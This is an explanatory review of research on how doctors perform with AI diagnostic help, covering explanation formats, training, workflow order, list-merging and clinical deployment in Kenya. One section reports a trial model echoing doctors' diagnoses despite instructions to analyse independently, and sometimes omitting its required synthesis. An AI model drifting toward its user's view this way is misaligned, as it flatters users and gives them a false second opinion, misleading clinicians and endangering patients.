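Some explanations don't measurably improve doctors' accuracy. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a map of the regions behind the prediction brought it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists who saw scores for individual features of an image did about as well as those with no explanation. Radiologists did best when they also saw example images, but the explanations could lead them to accept a wrong prediction.

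An explanation can also help a doctor check one part of an answer but not another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about a tool that judges how far a cancer has spread. With one type of explanation, radiologists could catch errors by checking the individual lesion but could not evaluate the logic of the overall classification. Similarly, the doctor with the kidney-stone rationale can check the urine result but not the claim that a stone fits best.

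### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of possibilities

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways a chatbot can present the same diagnosis, in a randomised experiment with GPT-4, by then an old model. The 101 US radiologists who took part had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Every case came with a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed their answers instead of choosing from a list.

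A control group of 24 worked without the model. Another 24 saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, and 23 saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The ranges in the last two columns cover both cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones.

| Format | GPT-4 right (of 20) | Doctors' gain over the control group, in points | Doctors gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Doctors gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
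|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 13 in first place, 16 on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 16 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Doctors who saw the step-by-step argument did best, 7.2 points above those who saw only the diagnosis and 9.7 points above those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

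The last column gives that conclusion little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, doctors gave its diagnosis about 30% of the time after reading its full argument and between 25% and 31% of the time after reading almost none of it. The argument seems to have helped mainly by making doctors accept right answers more often, which is a real benefit but is persuasion as much as checking.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It got one more of the 20 cases right than when it gave the diagnosis alone, which could add up to 5 points to the score of a doctor who followed it and account for much of the 7.2-point lead over that format. The list had the right disease in first place in three fewer cases than the step-by-step argument, which could lower a doctor's score by up to 15 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation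 were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, its advantage was no longer significant, but they point out that this also removes the cases in which the model's help made the most difference. The lead over the other two formats also lost significance when they adjusted for the doctors' experience and skills.

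The list's poor result fits poorly with Fok and Weld's prediction about the three exits. A list of five candidates, with a reason for each, lets a doctor compare them, which a single argument doesn't. Yet in the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, doctors with the list gave that choice about three times in four, even though the right disease was lower on the list in three of those cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diseases. Length can't explain the result, because the lists averaged 209 words and the arguments 189.

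The two findings may be compatible. Fok and Weld imagined a program that draws the best path to every exit of a maze, so a person can measure the paths and compare them. GPT-4 ranked the diseases by likelihood but gave only short justifications, so the doctor had little to test the ranking with.

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments for four wrong diagnoses were no better at rejecting them than colleagues who had seen hardly any reasoning. None of the four explanations was correct, so a careful doctor could in principle have found a flaw in each. Finding it is probably much easier for someone who already knows the right diagnosis.

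Doctors might find flaws more easily if a model's explanations followed the way they reason. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with prompts for four clinical styles of reasoning. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* lists these as differential diagnosis, intuitive reasoning, analytical reasoning and Bayesian inference, in which each new finding changes the probability of a disease. But a familiar form does not guarantee that doctors will catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists most often accepted GPT-4's errors when it gave a differential diagnosis, the form closest to ordinary clinical practice.

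### Readers who can judge the reasons and readers who can't

If an explanation helps only people who know enough to verify it, experts should use it better than novices. The evidence partly supports this, but most experiments recruited only one of these groups. The participants in Kayser and colleagues' study, who relied too heavily on text explanations, were not radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues studied radiologists, who were no more likely to follow wrong advice when it included a step-by-step argument than when it gave only a diagnosis. The studies also used different models, images and styles of text, so expertise is only one possible reason for the different results.

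In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists and other physicians read X-rays with or without marks showing where the suggested condition could be seen. The marks helped the non-specialists, but all of the advice was correct. A reader who followed every mark without thinking would have got every case right, so the experiment can't show whether the non-specialists learned from the explanations or just followed them.

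The 2022 chest X-ray experiment tested both radiologists and non-radiologists, and some of the advice they received was wrong. The tool also displayed a confidence level, which the researchers had chosen at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes drawn on the X-ray helped non-radiologists more than typical examples did if the stated confidence was high, and equally if it was low. Radiologists gained from boxes only when the confidence was low. The researchers think that confident boxes especially swayed non-specialists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of unconfident examples. Non-specialists who responded to the confidence level were relying on a number unrelated to whether the advice was right. But the boxes were also more precise when the stated confidence was high, so non-specialists may have been responding to that precision instead.

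The most direct evidence on LLM rationales comes from a study that Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers interpreted chest imaging with a model's suggestions. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better rationales made readers less likely to reject right suggestions and more likely to accept wrong ones. Expertise reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions more than the reader's own confidence did. RT Medical also reports that subspecialised readers resisted a well-written argument for a wrong diagnosis, while the others accepted it. The study had only ten readers, but its finding on expertise matches the mammogram experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions.

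Explanations helped experienced doctors too. Among radiologists reading cases from their own subspecialty, Spitzer and colleagues found that the step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 13.0 points over the control group. In the dermatology study, doctors improved at every level of experience, but only three of the 46 were still in training, so this is weak evidence about beginners.

In these experiments, reasons helped most when the advice was right and the reader might otherwise have rejected it. They added little when the prediction alone had persuaded readers, as with the neurosurgeons. They did the most harm when the advice was wrong but the supporting statements were accurate or relevant, especially if the reader lacked the specialist knowledge to see what was missing.

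### Evidence without a verdict

All these explanations came with an answer to accept or reject. Fok and Weld describe an alternative in which the system gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the person to decide. They expect this to make people less likely to be swayed by the system's first suggestion, but to take more time and effort. For the man with pain in his side, the chatbot would list what supports a kidney stone, what supports an aneurysm, and which expected findings nobody has looked for, such as the state of the artery, instead of naming a kidney stone as the answer.

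*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested part of this idea with one board-certified radiologist, who answered questions using the same retrieved passages as the models. The radiologist was substantially more accurate with the passages than without them. On a second set of questions, from another institution's board examination, the gain was not statistically significant. One radiologist's results can't show how other doctors would do. A passage can also contain the answer to an exam question, but a doctor diagnosing the man with the aneurysm from similar passages would still have to decide to scan him.

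## Do training and a fixed order of work close the gap?

In the 2023 diagnosis trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one reason, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they did not test it. Training should help if doctors don't know how to use a chatbot, and fixing the order in which doctor and model work might help if the problem is when and how doctors receive the chatbot's opinion. Researchers have tried both, and some have also used a rule to combine the two opinions instead of leaving that decision to the doctor.

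### A 20-hour course in Pakistan

Before their trials with planted errors, Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues tested whether trained doctors do better with a chatbot than without one. The Lahore University of Management Sciences reports that every doctor in the trial completed 20 hours of training in using AI tools, including how to recognise wrong answers. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output.

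The researchers enrolled 60 licensed doctors between December 2024 and May 2025, and 58 finished. After the course, they randomly assigned the doctors to use either GPT-4o plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Graders used the same kind of structured-reflection grid as in the US trial.

In the preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with GPT-4o scored an average of 71.4% and control doctors 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (22.8 to 32.2), or about five of the 19 points on Goh and colleagues' rubric. The difference is far larger than the 8 percentage points the researchers had planned the trial to detect, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Both groups spent a little over ten minutes on each case.

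GPT-4o alone still outscored the doctors who used it, by 11.5 points (5.5 to 17.5), so its score was about 83%. CW Pakistan's *LUMS Faculty Research On AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis Published In Nature Health Journal* (2026) reports that *Nature Health* has since published the trial and gives the same two averages, rounded to 71% and 43%.

Both groups of doctors had taken the course, so the trial measures what GPT-4o added for trained doctors but not what the course added. If untrained doctors with GPT-4o would also have scored 71%, the 20-hour course would have added nothing to that score. If they would have scored only 50%, the course would account for most of the benefit. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a trial that also includes untrained doctors, some with GPT-4o and some without.

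The course might even have widened the gap between the groups. Doctors who spent 20 hours learning to use GPT-4o and then had to work without it may have been less motivated than doctors who never expected to use it.

### A control score of 43%

Control doctors in Pakistan scored 31 points lower than those in the US trial, whose median was 74%. The doctors in Pakistan who had GPT-4o scored 71.4%, slightly below the US doctors without a chatbot. A benefit of 27.5 points was not possible in the US trial, because it would have put the median score above 100%.

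Some of the 31-point gap may come from how the two studies measured performance. The Pakistani figure is a mean and the US figure a median, and a few very low scores can pull a mean down more than a median. The Pakistani cases may also have been harder or the graders stricter. But either would also have lowered the model's score, and GPT-4o's 83% is only nine points below the 92% that GPT-4 scored in the US. On that rough comparison, harder cases or stricter grading would explain about a third of the gap.

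Differences between the US and Pakistani doctors probably explain much of the rest. Most of the US doctors worked in internal medicine at three academic centres, while registration in Pakistan was open to surgeons as well as physicians. LUMS also describes Pakistan's health system as having too few specialists and too many patients per doctor.

Some of the 27.5-percentage-point difference may reflect fuller answers, as in the US management trial, because doctors who had not seen such a scoring grid before may have known more than they wrote down. A score of 42.6% is about 8 points out of 19. A doctor could earn that by naming three plausible diseases (3 points), choosing a plausible but second-best final diagnosis (1 point), proposing a partly right next step (1 point) and earning only 3 of the 12 points for findings.

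Other studies also found larger benefits where doctors started lower. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors from one hospital diagnosed five cases alone, then again after seeing a model's candidate diagnoses. Doctors who had just finished residency scored significantly lower than the blood specialists on the first attempt but not on the second. But with only seven doctors at each level of experience, the study could easily have missed a remaining difference. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that AI help improved accuracy most for diseases with an incidence below 1 in 100,000, which doctors had diagnosed worst without it.

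The doctors in Pakistan also closed more of the gap to the model, so their low starting point does not fully explain their larger gain. In the US trial, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by about 2 points, an eighth of the 16-point gap between control doctors and the model. In Pakistan, access raised scores by 27.5 points, about seven tenths of a 39-point gap. The course could be the reason, but doctors who are less sure of their own answers may also be more willing to accept a chatbot's, with or without a course.

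In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered doctors' scores even though the doctors had taken the same kind of course. Doctors in that trial who received only unaltered GPT-4o recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 71.4% for the doctors in the other trial who had to question GPT-4o themselves. The two trials enrolled different doctors and may have used different cases, but the comparison suggests that even after a course, doctors may get less from a chatbot they have to question than from an answer already written out for them.

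LUMS reports that the doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. But a group that does worse on average will still score higher in some cases because scores vary. In the planted-error trial, scores in the group with unaltered advice had a standard deviation of 19.7 points. If the doctors' scores here varied about as much and the model's about half as much, doctors who trailed by an average of 11.5 points would score higher in roughly 30% of cases. The 31% therefore doesn't show by itself that doctors are dependably better at a particular type of case. To show that, researchers would have to name the type in advance and test it on new cases.

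### Doctor first or model first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a fixed order of work instead of training the doctors. Their trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used the same six cases and 19-point rubric as the 2023 diagnosis trial. The 70 US doctors, 39 of them residents, used a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. The model had to analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's and then write a synthesis of the two.

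| Step | Doctor first (43 doctors) | Model first (27 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills in the grid with the help of UpToDate, PubMed or Google | Pastes the whole case into the chatbot |
| 2 | Pastes the case and the completed grid into the chatbot | Reads the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps |
| 3 | Reads the model's analysis, followed by the synthesis | Writes an analysis and can ask for the synthesis |
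| 4 | Can question the model about any of it | Can question the model about any of it |
| 5 | Keeps or changes each answer | Submits the final answers |

The synthesis is a table that lists each candidate disease, whether the doctor, the model or both proposed it, and a short comment on the evidence for and against it. For example, if the doctor had suspected bleeding in the 76-year-old man whose leg pain began after a procedure on his coronary artery, and the model had suggested cholesterol embolism, the table would list both and show who proposed each. The doctor would then have to consider both.

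Doctors averaged 85% when they used the model first and 82% when they used it second, compared with 75% for doctors with usual resources only. The benefit was 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) for using the model first and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) for using it second. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

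The benefit was larger for the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the grid that matters most to a patient. On this part, worth up to 4 points, the doctors who answered first gained 14.9 percentage points after reading the model's analysis. They improved this part in 52 cases, including eight where the score rose from zero to full marks, and made it worse in 12. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored higher still, by 8.9 percentage points (1.1 to 16). The two groups were about equally good at listing evidence for and against each disease.

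Doctors could benefit from the chatbot without conversing with it. Of the 43 who went first, 14 typed only the required case and answers, and all 14 changed something after reading the model's reply.

Everett and colleagues took the 75% baseline from the answers that doctors in the doctor-first group wrote before consulting the model, not from a separate control group. The 6.8-point gain therefore includes any improvement from looking at the case again. The comparison with the model-first group has a different problem, because doctors who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first answer, which would lower the baseline and make both orders look better. However, the 75% is close to the 74% median in the 2023 trial, which is evidence against a large drop in effort.

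The researchers also randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors instead of individuals, so the two groups were less alike than would be expected from the number of participants. For example, the doctor-first group had thirteen doctors from Columbia University and the model-first group had four.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2023 trial to the tailored chatbot, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both. But the doctors in the two trials also differed. Only six of the 70 here had never used generative AI, while 14 of the 50 in the earlier trial had used an LLM once at most. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the full case, which doctors in the earlier trial often didn't do. The benefit was 9.9 points here and 2 points in 2023, a difference of about 8 points with an interval of roughly 0 to 16. For the doctor-first order, the interval for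 the difference runs from about −2 to 11. The new workflow is probably better than an open chat window, but testing that directly would require assigning doctors to one or the other.

### Did the model keep to its own view?

The doctor-first order is meant to give the doctor two independent opinions, but the model's opinion often moved towards the doctor's. Its instructions were to complete its own analysis of the case before considering anything the doctor had written. The facilitator noticed in the transcripts that it didn't seem to do this, and the researchers checked 58 exchanges, 29 from each order.

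In these exchanges, the model listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time after seeing them. When the researchers compared lists the model wrote without seeing any doctor's answers with those of matched doctors from the other group, the figure was 3%. For next steps, the lists overlapped completely in 52% of exchanges when the model had seen the doctor's proposals and in 24% when it had not. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample covers only two of the six cases and GPT-4o judged whether diagnoses matched, but the difference between 48% and 3% is too large for either limitation to explain.

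This damages the synthesis, which will count the doctor's diagnoses as points of agreement even when the model has only repeated them. The harm is limited because the model gives five diagnoses, leaving room for two the doctor had not considered. Everett and colleagues link the drift to chatbot training, which rewards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

The drift may be hard to prevent with instructions, because the model did not reliably follow the explicit ones it had. In 10% of the doctor-first cases it also left out the synthesis. The model-first order avoids the problem, but a doctor who has read the model's list is no longer independent. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model's analysis is more persuasive when doctors see it before they have formed a view, which would also explain why the model-first group did better on final diagnoses.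 This influence on doctors helps as long as the model is usually right.

Doctors did catch some errors. In one case, the model described a patient as having a fever, although the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. The doctor pointed this out, and the model immediately agreed. But a model that tends to agree with its user might have accepted a wrong correction just as readily.

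### Merging lists that doctor and model made separately

Researchers can keep the doctor's and the model's opinions independent by collecting them separately and combining them with a formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this with 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and solve cases. They had 40,762 diagnosis lists from doctors and asked five models to each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case. The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, all since superseded.

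Doctors and models use different names for the same disease, so software first matched each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Each disease then got a score for its position on each list, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The researchers gave more weight to more accurate sources, and the disease with the highest total ranked first on the merged list.

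The invented example below gives the doctor and the model equal weight. The right diagnosis is in bold.

| Patient | Doctor's list | Model's list | Highest scores after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with leg pain after a heart procedure | Bleeding, **cholesterol embolism**, narrowed spinal canal | **Cholesterol embolism**, spinal infection, muscle inflammation | **Cholesterol embolism** 1/2 + 1 = 1.5; bleeding 1 |
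| Woman with sudden breathlessness | **Clot in the lung**, pneumonia, panic attack | Panic attack, **clot in the lung**, asthma | **Clot** 1 + 1/2 = 1.5; panic attack 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 |
| Man with pain in his side | Kidney stone, muscle strain, **leaking aneurysm** | Kidney stone, kidney infection, **leaking aneurysm** | Kidney stone 1 + 1 = 2; **aneurysm** 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 |

The doctor and the model each put the right disease first for one of the three patients, and the merged list does so for two. For the man with leg pain and the breathless woman, the doctor and the model made different mistakes. The wrong first choice was low on the other list or missing from it, while the right disease was on both lists. For the man with pain in his side, both made the same mistake, and merging only made the wrong answer look more certain.

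Merging can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the doctor had put bleeding first and left out cholesterol embolism, and the model had put cholesterol embolism first and bleeding second, bleeding would win by 1.5 to 1. Cholesterol embolism would stay on top only if the model's list counted for more than twice as much as the doctor's. Under this formula, it also takes at least three lists to lift a disease to the top if none of them put it first, because two second places add up to no more than one first place.

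In the real data, merging one doctor's diagnoses with one model's was more accurate than using either alone, for every model, including those that were better than the average doctor. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and a single doctor had it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Doctors missed it in 49% of cases, and the models had it in 31% to 51% of those.

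For the strongest model, these figures imply that out of 100 cases, only the model has the right diagnosis in about 25, only the doctor in about 10, and neither in about 24. Adding one doctor could therefore raise the share of lists that include the right diagnosis from about 66% to at most 76%, because the doctor can contribute only those 10 or so cases. If the doctor and the model missed the same diseases, no formula for combining their answers would improve on the model.

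Models' diagnoses resemble one another more than they resemble doctors', especially when the models are wrong. Adding a doctor to a group of models therefore brings more diversity than adding another model. Combining several doctors' diagnoses also helped without any AI, and five doctors together missed the right diagnosis in only 22% of cases. Still, groups of doctors did better when one of the two best models replaced a member.

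Zöller and colleagues expect smaller improvements in practice, because the platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases and left out routine ones. Two of the paper's authors cofounded the platform and have a financial interest in it.

In a test on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, residents and models read each other's lists of diagnoses instead of having a formula merge them. The residents' diagnoses improved after they saw the list from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models. A single resident's list sometimes raised a model's accuracy and sometimes lowered it, but a pooled list from several residents consistently raised it. One doctor's mistake can mislead a model, but several doctors tend to make different mistakes, so each mistake carries less weight in a pooled list.

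The doctor's contribution may shrink as models improve. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, a preprint on image-based diagnostic puzzles, reports 15.4 cases that only Claude 3.7 got right for every case that only physicians got right. In Zöller and colleagues' data, the ratio was about 2.5 to 1 for the strongest model. The two studies used different cases and doctors, so the ratios don't measure a trend. But at 15 to 1, a formula for combining the doctor's and the model's diagnoses would do more harm than good if it gave the doctor's much weight, and would almost always return the model's answer if it gave them little.

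### A second doctor when the first disagrees with the model

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler rule for yes-or-no decisions. A doctor and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second doctor, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides. The researchers calculated what the rule would have produced on 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis and colonoscopy, but did not test it in a live trial. None of the medical datasets involved a chatbot.

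The rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 points overall (3.73 to 5.27). When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time, while a second person who had not seen it reached the same answer 71% of the time. The rule did worse when the AI disagreed and was wrong, because people shown the advice kept their right answer 80% of the time, while the second person agreed with them 47% of the time. Out of 100 cases, the AI disagreed and was right in about 21 and wrong in about 13, so the rule gained about eight right answers in the first group and lost about four in the second.

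The rule doesn't always beat the AI alone. Berger and colleagues found that when advised people did worse than the AI, the rule narrowed the gap. Their simplified model, in which everyone's errors are independent, shows when the rule can beat the AI. If each doctor is right with probability *d* and the AI with probability *a*, the rule gives the right answer with probability *d*² + 2*d*(1 − *d*)*a*. The first term is the chance that both doctors are right, and the second is the chance that exactly one is right and the AI agrees with that doctor.

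| Each doctor right | AI right | Rule right | Cases that need a second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 82.6% | 38% |
| 70% | 90% | 86.8% | 34% |
| 80% | 90% | 92.8% | 26% |

When doctors are right 70% of the time, the rule beats the AI only until the AI reaches about 84% accuracy. When doctors are right 80% of the time, that limit rises to about 94%. In practice the limits are lower, because doctors and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. Berger and colleagues also found that the rule's benefit depends on how good the second doctor is. People paired with a weak second judge did slightly worse than those simply shown the AI's advice, while pairing people with a strong one helped most. The researchers suggest giving the role to senior clinicians, who would see only the disputed cases.

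The rule is harder to apply to an open diagnosis. A doctor and a chatbot can disagree and both be wrong, and the second doctor may then name a third disease, which leaves no majority.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost | Compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course (Pakistan, GPT-4o, 2024–25) | 20 hours per doctor, no extra time per case | Assisted doctors 11.5 points lower |
| Doctor first, then GPT-4 (2024–25) | 688 seconds per case | 5 points lower, not significant |
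| GPT-4 first, then doctor (2024–25) | 631 seconds per case | 2 points lower, not significant |
| Merged lists (five models, 2025 paper) | A separate list from the doctor, and software to match terms | Higher for every model |
| Second doctor for disagreements (10 datasets) | A second doctor in 22% to 49% of cases | Higher only while the AI is not much better than the doctors |

Twenty hours of training, spread over 1,000 difficult cases, comes to a little over a minute per case. But the models and their interfaces change every few months, and nobody knows whether a course helps or, if it does, how long the benefit lasts.

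A fixed order of work adds time to every consultation. In an hour, the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study completed an average of 4.0 cases with the model first and 3.4 with the doctor first, compared with about five in the 2023 trial. Their hour also included a demonstration, so the workflow accounts for only part of the drop. When the researchers left out the six doctors who had not followed instructions, the doctor-first order took 92 seconds longer per case than the model-first order. A doctor who used the doctor-first order for 20 patients a day would spend about half an hour more than with the model-first order, so it makes more sense for the few patients whose diagnosis is in doubt.

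The second-doctor rule needs the most doctors' time. If each judgement takes ten minutes, the rule adds between two and five minutes of another doctor's time to the average case. Some hospitals already have two radiologists read the same mammogram, but few clinics have a spare doctor for every disputed case.

None of these remedies has produced doctors who reliably beat the model they were using. The trained doctors in Pakistan were clearly behind it. Everett and colleagues' doctors came close, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they matched it, particularly since the model's score rests on only 30 answers. The abstract gives that score as 90%, which appears to be the median of 89.5% rounded up. The doctors' scores are means, and the model's mean was 87%. The prompt also didn't ask the model to rank its seven next steps, and the graders counted only the first three,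 which may have lowered its score.

Merged lists outperformed the models, but a formula produced them, and no doctor had to accept the result. Zöller and colleagues propose showing the merged list to the doctor responsible for the patient and measuring whether the final diagnosis improves.

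## What is known from real clinics?

In the trials described so far, doctors worked on cases that researchers gave them. In ordinary practice, doctors decide for themselves whether to consult an LLM, and surveys suggest that those who do mostly use it for tasks other than diagnosis.

### How many doctors use LLMs, and for what

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of responding US physicians said they use AI in their work, compared with 38% in 2023 (AMA, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*). The survey covered all AI tools, not only LLMs. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) breaks the answers down by task. Of nearly 1,700 respondents, 39% use AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to document visits or billing codes.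 Only 17% use it to help with diagnosis, and some of them may be referring to software that reads scans.

*General practitioners adoption of generative artificial intelligence* reports a January 2025 survey in which 25% of 1,005 UK general practitioners (GPs) said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text, in clinical practice. The magazine Pulse gives the 2024 figure as 20%. Among the users, 35% wrote up appointments with it, 27% asked it for a differential diagnosis and 24% asked about treatment options. So about 7% of all the GPs surveyed used it to suggest diagnoses. The sample came from members of a website for doctors, who may be keener on technology than other GPs, and the percentages don't show how often GPs used it.

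These surveys don't separate general chatbots such as ChatGPT from medical products that cite sources. One such product is OpenEvidence, which draws on published medical research. Its maker estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily, a figure O'Reilly repeats. That fits poorly with the AMA's finding that only 39% of physicians use any AI to summarise research, even occasionally. Doctors may be using OpenEvidence for other tasks, or the survey's respondents may be unusual, but the company also has an interest in a high number.

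The closest British data to a breakdown by product covers who supplied the tool. Nuffield Trust's *AI* reports that 13% of GPs use tools supplied by their practice, 11% use tools they found themselves and 4% use both. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that GPs under 35 were almost twice as likely as those over 55 to use tools they found themselves (15% and 8%). A practice can check and monitor a tool it bought, but it may not know about a chatbot on a GP's phone. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 95% of GPs had received no formal training in using these tools, so the results from doctors in Pakistan who took a 20-hour course may not apply to them.

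### A second check on every visit in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clinicians had to click a button to use it, and did so in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%) over eight months. Use rose from 4% to 47% in that period, according to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*. The study also drew on interviews and focus groups with 42 staff members, and concluded that clinicians will underuse a tool they have to ask for, because confident clinicians won't ask.

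Penda then rebuilt the tool so that nobody had to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Each time the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the patient's complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of what deserves an alert. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

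- Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In early tests, the model also raised red alerts when a patient's history lacked details that Penda's clinicians don't routinely record, so Penda loosened the threshold to keep clinicians from starting to ignore the alerts.

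From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, which is also the number left after exclusions. The software still ran for the clinicians without the tool and recorded its alerts but didn't display them, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged.

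### What counted as an error

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Diagnosis errors included main diagnoses that were probably wrong and missed second problems, such as anaemia visible in a blood test. Treatment errors included unsuitable medicines and missing advice or follow-up plans.

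Korom and colleagues report how much errors fell and how many visits it took to prevent one. This table shows the approximate error rates implied by those two figures for the main study period, from 1 March.

| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
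| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, but clinicians who had it still made diagnostic errors in more than a quarter of visits. Results for diagnosis and treatment were similar after adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics.

The raters saw only the clinicians' typed notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician asked about a cough but didn't write down the answer, a rater might judge the history incomplete. A reminder to fill in the notes would remove that error without changing the visit. This could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, the area that improved most. It explains less of the improvement in treatment, because clinicians with the tool also prescribed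 fewer unsuitable medicines.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the category). Random disagreement tends to make a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't undermine the finding that errors fell. But it makes the error rates themselves uncertain, since another panel might have counted far more or far fewer errors.

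Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. The models' ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The models' ratings deserve less weight because clinicians had revised their notes in response to feedback from another OpenAI model, which Korom and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the results.

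Visits also took longer. The median clinician spent 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. If visits don't overlap, a clinician using the tool would see about one fewer patient per hour.

### How clinicians' response to the alerts changed

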